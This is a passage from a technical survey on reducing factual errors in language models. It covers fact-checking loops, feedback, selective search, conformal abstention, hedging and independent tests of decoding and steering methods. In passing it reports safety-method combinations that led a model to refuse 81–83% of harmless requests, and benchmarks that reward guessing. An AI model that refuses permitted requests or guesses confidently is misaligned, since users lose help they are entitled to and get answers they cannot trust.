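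Checking citations misses claims that have none, and a false claim passes if the cited source makes the same error. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) therefore runs its own searches and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. A report's score is the fraction of its statements labeled right, so unknown statements lower it too.

Even human experts find this kind of checking hard. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked reports in their own fields, including some claims whose status the researchers already knew. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. Four-fifths of the claims were unsupported ones planted as errors, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of those, even if they also got every sound claim wrong.

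In later rounds, the specialists instead settled cases in which an AI checker disputed the existing verdict and argued for another. After four rounds, their accuracy reached 90.9%. Seeing the same claims again may have helped, but the result also suggests that experts are better at weighing evidence than at finding all of it themselves.

The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches widely, and generates follow-up questions about details missing from its source summaries. It was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an older checker built for simple facts. The benchmark's labels include corrections from AI checkers, which may favour such systems.

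### Where the loop goes wrong

Errors accumulate across the steps. Suppose the search finds the necessary evidence for 80% of false claims, the judge detects the contradiction in 90% of those cases, and the model rewrites 90% of those claims correctly. The loop then corrects 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the false claims. This figure doesn't account for any true claims that the loop makes false.

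Splitting a draft can separate a claim from its context. "It submitted its report in 2016" is useless as a search query unless the system replaces "it" with the commission's name. Claims also depend on one another. A model that was asked whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five answered that he has five fingers and so needs only one hand. RARR found that he has four fingers on each hand and corrected the number, but it left the conclusion that he needs only one hand. DeepFact-Eval avoids some of these problems by judging whole sentences in the context of the report, although one doubtful detail then makes the entire sentence fail.

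The judge can misread good evidence because it is a language model. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and replaced NBC with MeTV. The editor still made mistakes when Gao and colleagues removed the judge. It changed a claim that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef to say that ships' ballast water had, because a page described ballast water as a major route for invasive species in general.

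Without evidence, models are poor at telling true statements from false ones. *Mirror* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on statements built from the right and wrong options of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 classified 67% to 73% of them correctly, depending on the field, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters classified 53% to 54% correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

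### When a model ignores correct feedback

A correct verdict helps only if the model acts on it. In another MMLU experiment, Yan and colleagues told models whenever an answer was incorrect and asked them to reflect and answer again. GPT-3.5 changed 65.6% of its wrong answers, Vicuna 74.1% and Llama 2 51.8%. GPT-3.5 therefore repeated about a third of its wrong answers despite this feedback. Changed answers could still be wrong, since each question had three wrong options.

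More detailed feedback works better but doesn't solve the problem. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and any worked solution, and after each wrong attempt it explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and factual recall.

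On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated it would reach if it used all the feedback. The best models remained 15% to 25% below that level on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of science questions.

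The test was generous because the loop left correct answers unchanged. On a question with four options, a model could succeed within four attempts by eliminating each rejected option, but models often kept returning to one or two. Neither overconfidence nor unfamiliar subject matter explained this, and different models got stuck on different questions. Failures on factual recall are harder to interpret, because a model that never learned a name cannot get it from a hint that conceals it. Some of those failures may therefore not be resistance to feedback. A search result that gives the name avoids this problem.

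More recent results also show that models don't always fix the flaws that feedback describes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested revisions of flawed replies with and without feedback describing the problem. When the researchers had planted the flaws, feedback raised the share fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. On more natural examples, the share rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Feedback helped the small model more, but almost half of its revisions of the natural examples still failed.

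One possible reason is that models rely too heavily on their own earlier reasoning. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examined this in small open models that received feedback from a larger one. The models had to avoid social stereotypes when answering ambiguous questions and continue a text without toxic language, so the study did not test factual accuracy.

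Feedback alone worked well. On questions about age stereotypes, it raised Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers from 58.6% to 98.8%. To compare the influence of feedback and reasoning, the researchers measured how much each reduced the model's surprise at the desired answer:

ratio = (−log probability with the feedback or reasoning) ÷ (−log probability with neither)

A lower ratio means more influence. The model's reasoning had more influence than the feedback, even though the feedback produced activations closer to those for a correct justification. The average toxicity score was 0.022 with feedback alone and 0.029 when the model also wrote out its reasoning. Both versions scored close to 100% on stereotypes, so the conflict had little practical effect there. Whether reasoning interferes with factual corrections in the same way remains to be tested.

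### How reliable different kinds of feedback are

Feedback from outside the model can also be wrong, and its reliability depends on what it is meant to establish.

| Source of feedback | What it can establish | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | Whether code runs and what it computes | The program solves the wrong problem |
| Authoritative record | What the responsible body has recorded | The entry is out of date or missing |
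| Web page | What its author published | The author is wrong or the page concerns something else |
| Another model | Whether a claim appears to match the evidence | It misreads the evidence or shares the misconception |

A program's output is the most dependable evidence for arithmetic, provided that someone has formulated the problem correctly. An agency's own current record is the best evidence of who heads it. Web pages cover far more subjects but need more checking. A checker is also more useful when its evidence is good. In Microsoft's customer-service test, feedback added 7.2 points with ideal evidence but only 3.3 with retrieved evidence.

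Another model is most useful for comparing a claim with evidence that someone has already found. Even then, human reviewers may disagree with it, as they sometimes did with OpenAI's fact-checker.

An operator should probably not rely on the model to rank sources, because source labels had almost no effect in Yang and colleagues' test. RARR's design lets the operator restrict searches to a chosen collection, such as a company's own records or a medical library.

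## Deciding when to check, answer or decline

An outside check takes time and money, and it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A system can limit both problems by combining introspection with external feedback. It uses an internal signal that takes little compute, such as token probabilities or agreement among samples, to pick out doubtful answers, and sends only those to the outside check. The gate that Zhang trained for self-revision worked the same way, but without outside evidence.

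### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a draft answer is wrong, *c* the cost of a check, and *L* the cost of giving a false answer instead of a right one. The check has a recovery rate *r* and a harm rate *h*. It removes an expected loss of *prL* by repairing wrong answers and adds (1 − *p*)*hL* by spoiling right ones, so it pays if:

*p* × *r* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *h* × *L* > *c*

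Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *h*) ÷ (*r* + *h*)

For a perfect check, this reduces to *p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose a check costs 2 cents, a false answer costs $1, and the check repairs 60% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above (0.02 + 0.02) ÷ 0.62, or about 6.5%. Suppose also that an internal signal accurately estimates the chance of error as 4% for 700 of 1,000 draft answers and 40% for the other 300.

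| Policy | Checks | False answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 148 | $148 |
| Check the 300 doubtful answers | 300 | 80 | $86 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 76 | $96 |

Checking the other 700 answers would cost $14 and remove only about three more false answers. If each false answer cost $10, the threshold would fall to 3.5% and checking every answer would be worth the cost.

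The harm rate can matter more than the price. At the rates Kale measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 on older facts, even a free search is worth running only if an answer is more than 17% likely to be wrong. But these rates are averages, and a search probably spoils fewer of the answers a model is sure of.

### FLARE: searching when the next words look doubtful

A long answer may contain one doubtful sentence among many safe ones. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which decides whether to search before each sentence:

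1. The model drafts the next sentence without any new documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, it turns the sentence into a search query, either by deleting the least probable tokens or by having a model write a question about them.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the retrieved documents in the prompt.
5. The system moves on to the next sentence, and discards the old documents when it next searches.

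Suppose a model drafts the sentence "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" and assigns the university's name a low probability. Searching for that sentence might return pages about the wrong university. The question "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" omits the mistake, so searching for it is more likely to find the University of Delaware.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003 on up to 500 examples per task. The first three rows show the percentage of exact matches, and the last shows an automatic score for factual consistency.

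| Task | No search | One search | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need two facts | 28.2 | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| Yes/no questions about everyday knowledge | 72.9 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| Ambiguous questions with long answers | 33.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Summaries of a topic | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 |

On the two-fact questions, most of the gain over a single search came from searching repeatedly with the upcoming sentence. Searching this way for every sentence, with no confidence test, already scored 48.8. The confidence test mainly reduced the number of searches on these questions, since accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for more than 60% of sentences. On the yes/no questions, the test also helped accuracy, which fell when the system searched for more than half of the sentences.

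FLARE usually worked well when it searched for 40% to 80% of sentences, so it needs many searches, and each one requires another call to the model. It brought no significant gain on two further datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of in-depth answers to open questions. It also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. A token can also have a low probability just because several wordings would work.

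### InEx: combining internal signals with other agents

Yang, Yuan and colleagues, in *InEx*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2026, combine introspection with outside verification in models that read images. The system needs no training and works as follows:

1. While the model writes, the system measures how widely its attention heads spread their attention over the text and over the image. It divides the entropy for the text by the entropy for the image. In the researchers' tests, a higher ratio went with more hallucinations.
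2. Where the ratio reaches 0.55, the system masks the attention heads concerned and feeds image features back into the model's computation.
3. This produces a second set of token scores. If the two sets are close, the system adds them. If they are far apart, it doubles the original scores and subtracts the new ones.
4. A text agent compares the finished answer with a detailed caption of the image. If the caption supports the answer, the system returns it.
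5. If not, the model revises its answer using the agent's feedback. An editing model then alters the image to match the new answer, and a visual agent accepts the answer if the edited image still closely resembles the original.
6. If the visual agent rejects it, the model revises again and the text agent checks the result against the caption. Steps 5 and 6 repeat up to a fixed limit.

Suppose a photo shows a seagull on a rock and the model answers "dolphin". The editing model would have to replace the bird, so the edited image should look noticeably different.

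In InEx, the internal signal triggers extra computation inside the model but doesn't determine whether an outside check takes place. The text agent checks every draft, and the result determines whether the system runs image editing, which takes more computation. The subtraction in step 3 is puzzling because it moves the answer away from the scores that the added image features produced.

One of the tests, POPE, measures how accurately a model identifies whether a named object appears in a photo. Yang and colleagues report that InEx raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, from 79.83% to 88.73% on the test's main set of photos, although the three results behind the 88.73% figure average 88.07%. With InEx, 45.1% of the model's free-form captions still mentioned an object that was not in the image, down from 50.0%.

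The ablations removed the internal step, the text agent and the visual agent, one or two at a time. On POPE, the six reduced versions scored between 83.20% and 87.77%, and the best came within about a point of the full system. The researchers write that each component helps when used alone, which is true on POPE. But on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their photos, two reduced versions scored 45.90% and 49.70%, below the unaided model's 50.00%. The full system scored 53.80%. InEx also improved on the unaided model with each of four image editors, and its accuracy levelled off after about four rounds of verification.

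These results may not carry over to text alone. In InEx, the image that settles the question is already in the prompt, and the agents check whether the answer is faithful to it. The closest text task is checking an answer against a supplied document. A question about who heads an agency comes with no such source, so someone has to find one. The entropy ratio and the image-editing test also have no direct equivalent without an image. In addition, the models tested had only 7 to 10 billion parameters.

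### Declining by instruction or during decoding

When no check is available or the check finds nothing, the system can decline. The simplest methods are to tell the model in the prompt that it may decline, or to have it compare its stated confidence with a threshold. Instructions can greatly change how often current models decline. For example, Epoch AI's instruction to guess almost eliminated declined answers. But instructions don't guarantee that a model declines the right questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

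Contrastive decoding with abstention builds the option to decline into the choice of each token. As Huang describes it, the model processes three prompts: the question alone, the question with a document, and a prompt that tells it to abstain. The system then combines the token scores *z*:

*z* = *w*ₘ × *z*(memory) + *w*_d × *z*(document) + (1 − *w*ₘ − *w*_d) × *z*(abstain)

The weights depend on how confident the model is with each source, compared with its confidence on prompts without content. If memory gets a weight of 0.1 and an irrelevant document gets 0.2, the abstaining prompt gets the remaining 0.7 and the model will probably decline. The basic version needs no calibration data, but it requires several predictions for every token. Because the weights measure confidence, a confidently held misconception would get a high weight.

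### What a conformal guarantee covers

Neither method says how many false answers will remain. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can put a limit on that number by setting a threshold on questions with known answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to whole answers:

1. Sample several answers to each question and have the model judge which ones match.
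2. Choose the answer with the most matches, and use the number of matches as its score.
3. Decline if the score is below a threshold λ.
4. Set λ using *n* calibration questions. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition below, where *w* is the number of those questions the system would answer wrongly.

(*w* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration questions and a target α of 5%, *w* can be at most 9. If requiring six matches leaves 14 wrong answers and requiring seven leaves 9, the threshold is seven.

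The guarantee is that the system answers a new question wrongly with probability at most α. This probability averages over the random choice of both the calibration questions and the new question. The guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. This holds if they all come independently from the same source. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability for the particular calibration set in use, but these are looser or need a wider safety margin.

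In tests with Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the limit. On a dataset with long answers, it declined less often than methods based on token probabilities, and it performed about as well as those methods on short trivia answers.

The 5% target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, including those left unanswered. A system that answers only 10% of questions and gets 40% of those wrong has an error rate of 4%, so it meets the target even though its answers are unreliable.

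Conformal factuality keeps part of an answer instead of declining to answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a draft into claims, score each one, and remove those below a threshold. In an answer about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, the system might remove an uncertain claim about the farm and keep the claim that he was born in Kentucky.

To set the threshold, they find for each calibration question the lowest level at and above which the reference supports every remaining claim. They sort these *n* levels from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, this is the 90th lowest. If the cases are exchangeable, the reference supports everything left in a new answer with probability at least 1 − α. If raising the threshold also only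 makes the answer less specific, and no two levels tie, this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), so in this example it would lie between 90% and 91%.

Mohri and Hashimoto report that the share of fully correct GPT-4 outputs rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics, while most claims remained.

This guarantee also has limits. It applies only to the average across questions, so a 90% average could combine 99% correctness on the four-fifths of questions about familiar subjects with 54% on the rest. It may fail if users start asking about subjects that the calibration questions didn't cover, or if the facts change. An answer counts as correct if the chosen reference supports its claims, so an answer that repeats an error in the reference can count as correct. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't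 ensure that answers are useful. According to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), output quality depends on how well the system scores individual claims and how many false ones the draft contains.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the original method counts an output as factual if the truth supports each claim separately. In a mathematical argument, the filter could therefore delete a step that later steps depend on and still satisfy the guarantee.

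### When guessing pays

Most benchmarks set the threshold for answering at zero. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, a preference that training on their ratings can reinforce. The argument about grading doesn't establish how much of current models' guessing comes from this incentive.

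Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers and an instruction that states it. For a confidence target *t*, a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *q* can then expect the following score from answering:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should decline, because its expected score is −0.2.

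The Omniscience Index, which deducts one point for each wrong answer, corresponds to a target of 50%. An adviser on drug doses might want a target of 90%, which means deducting 9 points for each wrong answer. An operator can put such a rule in the prompt of a frozen model, but the rule works only if the model's confidence is informative. In the audit described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time but gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 98%. With a target of 90%, it would answer almost everything and lose about 0.8 points per question on average (0.82 − 0.18 × 9).

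Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing convincing.

### Expressing doubt instead of declining

When a model declines questions it is unsure about, it withholds some right answers along with wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias call this loss the "utility tax" in their May 2026 position paper, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 out of 750 on a set of 1,000 questions.

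The loss would still be about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. In the factual tests that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.85. They conjecture that models may never separate their true answers from their false ones well enough to avoid the loss, and that most recent gains in accuracy came from storing more facts.

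As an alternative to declining, Yona and colleagues propose that a model answer and state how sure it is. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is right about 60 of them. Declining all 100 would withhold the 60 right answers, whereas hedging ("I think it was 1998, but I'm not certain") would give them to the user with a warning. Yona and colleagues want the wording to match the model's internal confidence in each answer, so that a hedge means the model might well give a different answer if asked again. They argue that this is easier than avoiding all errors because it depends on the model reporting its own state, not on its answers being correct.

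This argument for hedging is strong when the user can judge or check an uncertain answer. It is weaker when a program reads the answer and drops the hedge, or when a user has to act at once. Because Yona and colleagues define hallucinations as confident errors, adding a suitable hedge to a false answer reduces hallucinations by definition, even though the user still gets the wrong date. They also acknowledge that current models convey their uncertainty poorly, and a model that hedges every answer helps the user no more than one that never hedges.

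They consider three objections. Work on expressing doubt might draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable, but they see the two aims as complementary. They also acknowledge that users may prefer decisive answers, but reply that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without interrupting the rest. Finally, better probes might reveal knowledge of the truth that present methods miss. They welcome research on such probes but doubt that a signal of the truth exists for every obscure fact.

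An agent could use the same confidence to decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds. Yona and colleagues argue that an agent's awareness of its own confidence matters more when it has tools, because without it the agent will search needlessly or fail to search when it should. They criticise tests that mark only the final answer, because a good search engine can hide a model's poor judgement of what it knows.

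### Errors that pass the gate

Suppose a model learned that Ortiz heads an agency and is sure of it, but Chen has since taken over. FLARE would not search, because the token probabilities would be high. Repeated samples would agree on Ortiz, so conformal abstention would allow the answer. A model that expressed its confidence faithfully would name Ortiz without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and write that only more knowledge can reduce them.

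Conformal abstention counts unanimous wrong answers as errors during calibration. If the model gives such answers to 8% of the calibration questions, the only threshold that meets a 5% error target is one that makes the system decline every question, so the guarantee still holds but the system is useless.

The rule for checking has the same weakness because it takes *p* from the internal signal. In the worked case, 28 of the 80 remaining false answers were among the 700 that the system never checked, even though the case assumed accurate estimates. If the signal gave a group of popular misconceptions a 1% chance of being false, the system would skip them too.

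An operator can add triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as searching whenever a question is about something that changes, like who holds an office. Yona and colleagues regard routing by type of question as a poor substitute for a model's ability to recognize its limits, but it would catch the Ortiz case, and Kale's comparison of fixed and optional search on changed facts gives it some support. This trigger would miss most misconceptions because they look like settled facts. For those, an operator could check every answer on subjects where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

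The operator can also check a random sample of the confident answers. In the worked case, checking 50 of the 700 would cost $1, and the sample would include two errors on average. This would correct few of the errors, but repeating it over many batches would show whether the 4% estimate was right and which subjects need a check every time.

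## Side effects, running costs and independent tests

Most of the evidence for decoding and steering methods comes from their designers, who usually test a method on the problem they built it for. An operator also needs to know how the method affects the model's performance on other tasks, how much time it adds and whether the gain appears on other models. Si and colleagues ran the widest test of these questions.

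### Eight methods on four open models

Si and colleagues applied eight methods to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the methods were designed to prevent harmful replies rather than false ones. Intention analysis, for example, has the model work out what the user wants before it answers. ROSE, a form of contrastive decoding, compares a prompt for good behaviour with one for bad behaviour.

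The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which each model ranked the best true answer first (MC1). Activation addition is mean-difference steering, here aimed at sycophancy.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 2's standard system prompt | 50.4 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 43.3 |
| Intention analysis | 47.6 | 34.6 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
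| Activation addition | 47.6 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 44.3 |
| Spectral editing for truthfulness | 48.3 | 33.4 | 30.6 | 40.9 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 48.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 38.2 |
| ROSE | 56.1 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 53.1 |

Si and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that edits to a model's internals are the better choice for truthfulness. ROSE had the largest gain on every model, up to 14.1 points, while no activation edit gained more than 3.2. With about 800 questions, differences of two or three points could be chance. DoLa hardly changed the three smaller models' scores and lowered the largest one's.

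The next table shows how the same methods affected the 70B model's score on the MMLU exam, its conversation quality and its speed. Gemma 3 27B, another language model, rated the 70B model's conversational replies from 1 to 10.

| Method | MMLU | Conversation | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 8.95 | 32.6 |
| Llama 2's standard system prompt | 55.7% | 8.94 | 34.4 |
| Intention analysis | 54.5% | 8.13 | 34.3 |
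| Activation addition | 63.8% | 6.40 | 36.9 |
| Spectral editing for truthfulness | 61.7% | 1.00 | 58.8 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 64.6% | 8.80 | 37.4 |
| ROSE | 48.8% | 8.29 | 68.6 |

ROSE gained 12 points on TruthfulQA and lost 15 on MMLU, but the MMLU scores are hard to interpret. Llama 2 scored 23.7% without any method, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Five combinations of model and prompt scored exactly 22.0%, as one would expect if the models chose the same letter every time. Si and colleagues used a bare template, with a question followed by "A:", and the models seem to have handled it worse when text was added. On the 8B model, ROSE lowered MMLU from 45.4% to 28.5%, but the standard system prompt alone lowered it to 28.4%. Much of ROSE's apparent loss of knowledge may therefore come from its extra prompt text, and a rerun with a normal exam format could settle this.

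ROSE also lowered Mistral's accuracy on a test of social bias from 86.7% to 67.7%, and the 70B model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88% to 70%.

### When multiple-choice tests miss the damage

Spectral editing gave the 70B model the lowest possible conversation score. The edited model's replies ran to about 500 tokens, apparently the limit, and it refused none of the harmful requests. Yet its TruthfulQA score changed by only 0.2 points and its MMLU score by 2.1. A version of the method aimed at social bias raised MMLU from 63.8% to 72.2% but lowered the conversation score to 1.8. Multiple-choice tests alone would have made these edits look harmless or useful.

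This is probably because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to compare a few given answers, while writing requires hundreds of good choices in a row. The settings also contributed. Si and colleagues used one threshold for the smaller models and another for the 70B model, without tuning the settings for each model, so a better-tuned edit might have done much less damage.

Activation addition cut Mistral's conversation score from 8.2 to 1.7, but the model's MMLU score stayed at exactly 55.6%, both with this version of the method and with a second one aimed at refusals. The vectors may have had no effect on how the MMLU test scored the model's answers.

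The conversation ratings can mislead too. SAGE, a prompt that asks for a safety judgement before the answer, raised the 70B model's rating to 9.7 but lowered its TruthfulQA score from 41.1% to 36.0%. The judge considered depth, creativity and detail as well as accuracy.

Narrower studies have found side effects more closely related to truthfulness. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction that made a model less sycophantic also made it agree less often with correct statements. A test containing only false claims would have missed this second effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an honesty edit applied only to tokens below an "honesty" threshold. On Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens also fell below the threshold, so the edit altered harmless text and the model's MMLU score dropped by 16 points.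 *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) observes that most steering studies check fluency or general benchmarks and largely overlook effects on related behaviour.

### Time and memory

On Llama 2 7B, ROSE took 19.3 seconds per answer, compared with 8.6 for ordinary decoding. Its answers were about 10% longer, so the time per token roughly doubled, as expected for a method that scores every token twice. It also used about 1 GB more memory during generation. Spectral editing added 2.7 GB of memory use before generation began, and 7.4 GB on the 70B model.

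Time per answer can understate a method's running cost if the method shortens the answers. One of the safety prompts, Goal Prioritization, increased the average input from 86 tokens to 896, but the answers came slightly faster because they were a quarter shorter. A customer who pays by the token would still pay for the longer prompt.

DoLa slows generation, but two studies differ on how much. Si and colleagues' figures for Llama 2 7B work out to 37.5 tokens per second for ordinary decoding and 22.8 for DoLa, a slowdown of 39%. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 39.4 and 35.5 for a Llama 2 model of the same size, a slowdown of 10%. The speeds for ordinary decoding are close, so the difference probably comes from how the studies implemented DoLa or counted its tokens.

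### Combining methods

Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of one prompt, one activation edit and one decoding method. None improved safety, truthfulness and social bias together. The best combination for truthfulness used intention analysis, spectral editing and ROSE, and raised the TruthfulQA score from 31.5% to 41.4%. This gain of 9.9 points is slightly more than the three methods' separate gains added together (8.3), so combining them did not reduce their benefit on this measure. But the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 40% to 81%, and its accuracy on the bias test fell from 46.1% to 35.8%.

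The researchers' overall favourite was the standard system prompt with spectral editing and DoLa. This combination raised the TruthfulQA score by only 2.2 points and increased the refusal rate for harmless requests to 83%, so it is an odd choice for anyone who wants useful answers. All eight tests used Llama 2 7B, an old and unusually cautious model, so they are weak evidence of how the combinations would behave on a newer one.

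### DoLa and similar methods on other models

Si and colleagues suggest that DoLa may have done poorly in their tests because they left out the worked examples its designers had put in the prompt. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) included six examples per prompt when they tested ten models in *Steering off Course*. They searched over layers and thresholds and reported the setting with the best MC1 score, which should favour DoLa. Only the original Llama and Pythia, another early model, gained clearly. Llama 3 did not change at either size, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. The missing examples therefore can't fully explain DoLa's weak results.

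Da Silva and colleagues also found a fault in DoLa's original scoring, which summed the token scores for each answer without first converting them back into probabilities. As a result, an answer's length could raise or lower its total. With the usual conversion, the MC2 gain for the 7B Llama model shrank from 23 points to 11.

One proposed explanation for DoLa's failure on newer models is that its basic assumption is wrong for them. In the models examined, right and wrong answers were both improbable in the early layers, and their probabilities began to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an early layer's prediction did little to separate them.

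In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) used language models to judge written answers for truth and informativeness. On Llama 3 8B, all seven DoLa settings scored slightly below ordinary decoding, at 58% to 60% against about 61%. Inference-Time Intervention scored 56% at best. Strengthening contrastive decoding raised the share of true answers from 84% to 93%, but it lowered the share of informative answers from 76% to 42% and the share that were both from 66% to 40%.

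Sun claims in the abstract that no such method improved significantly on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, but the table of results for the full set includes only one, a trained add-on that adjusts token scores. The main comparison of DoLa, contrastive decoding and Inference-Time Intervention used 100 questions, too few to detect a modest gain, and Sun had to rewrite DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention for the newer model. These results make large gains unlikely but do not rule out small ones.

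Asking the model to reason before answering did better. It raised accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA from 75.6% to 81.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 62.8% to 78.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama's score from 61% to 73% but lowered Qwen's by 0.6 points. Llama's result seems to come from 200 questions, and the gain might be smaller on the full set. Having the model criticise and revise its answer gained 12.5 points on those 200 questions but only 3.1 on the full set.

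Scores can depend more on the judge than on the method. Sun's trained add-on scored 1 point above ordinary decoding with one judge, 3 points below with the same judge given more detailed instructions, and 21 points below with a different judge.

Si, Sun, Da Silva and their colleagues all used open models released by the end of 2024. There are no tests on the strongest models of 2026, and few outsiders have the access to run them. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tried four methods on models that process audio, and found that DoLa's effect varied with the model and the type of question. DoLa did not help any of the models on questions about obscure details.

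### Fewer errors or fewer claims

A model describing a photo can avoid naming wrong objects by naming fewer objects overall. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the reported progress on image-reading models comes from naming fewer objects. They tested six methods on three models of about 7 billion parameters each, and counted the false and real objects in each description.

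The rate of false objects and the share of real objects mentioned tended to fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 in one test. For LLaVA-1.5, a method called CEI cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 46.6% to 31.0%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 79.6% to 68.6%. Two contrastive methods designed to reduce false objects, VCD and M3ID, increased them on all three models.

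Mentioning fewer objects explains only part of the improvement, though. Dropping objects at random would have left the false share of all mentions unchanged, but CEI lowered it from 14.8% to 9.5%. If correct mentions fell in proportion to the coverage of real objects, CEI removed about half of the false mentions and one in seven of the true ones. Some users would want such a filter and others would not. CAAC did even better on a second set of images, where it cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 23.0% while coverage of real objects fell only from 48.7% to 48.3%. Both methods are Fazli and colleagues' own, so these results need an independent check.

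The gains did not carry over to harder questions about images. On a multiple-choice test of perception, reasoning, science and mathematics, accuracy fell in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and method. The models scored only 28% to 35%, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so many of these changes may be noise. The results give no evidence that the models used the images better.

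### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of two methods gives both the same evidence. If only one system can search, the difference in their results mostly reflects the search. Huang asks that comparisons of search strategies use one document collection and report separately whether the system found the evidence and whether it answered correctly. Si and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly rewrite a draft, because those methods ran too slowly, and did not test retrieval. Their study therefore doesn't show whether an operator would do better to use the extra time that ROSE takes for a search.

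Fair comparisons also need equal coverage, meaning that each method answers the same share of questions. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) reports that one model with DoLa gave truthful answers to 82.75% of TruthfulQA's questions, but it answered 54.5% with "I have no comment". If the judge counted all of those replies as truthful, 62% of the model's other answers were truthful. DoLa should be compared with the same model without it, withholding that model's least confident answers until it declines equally often.

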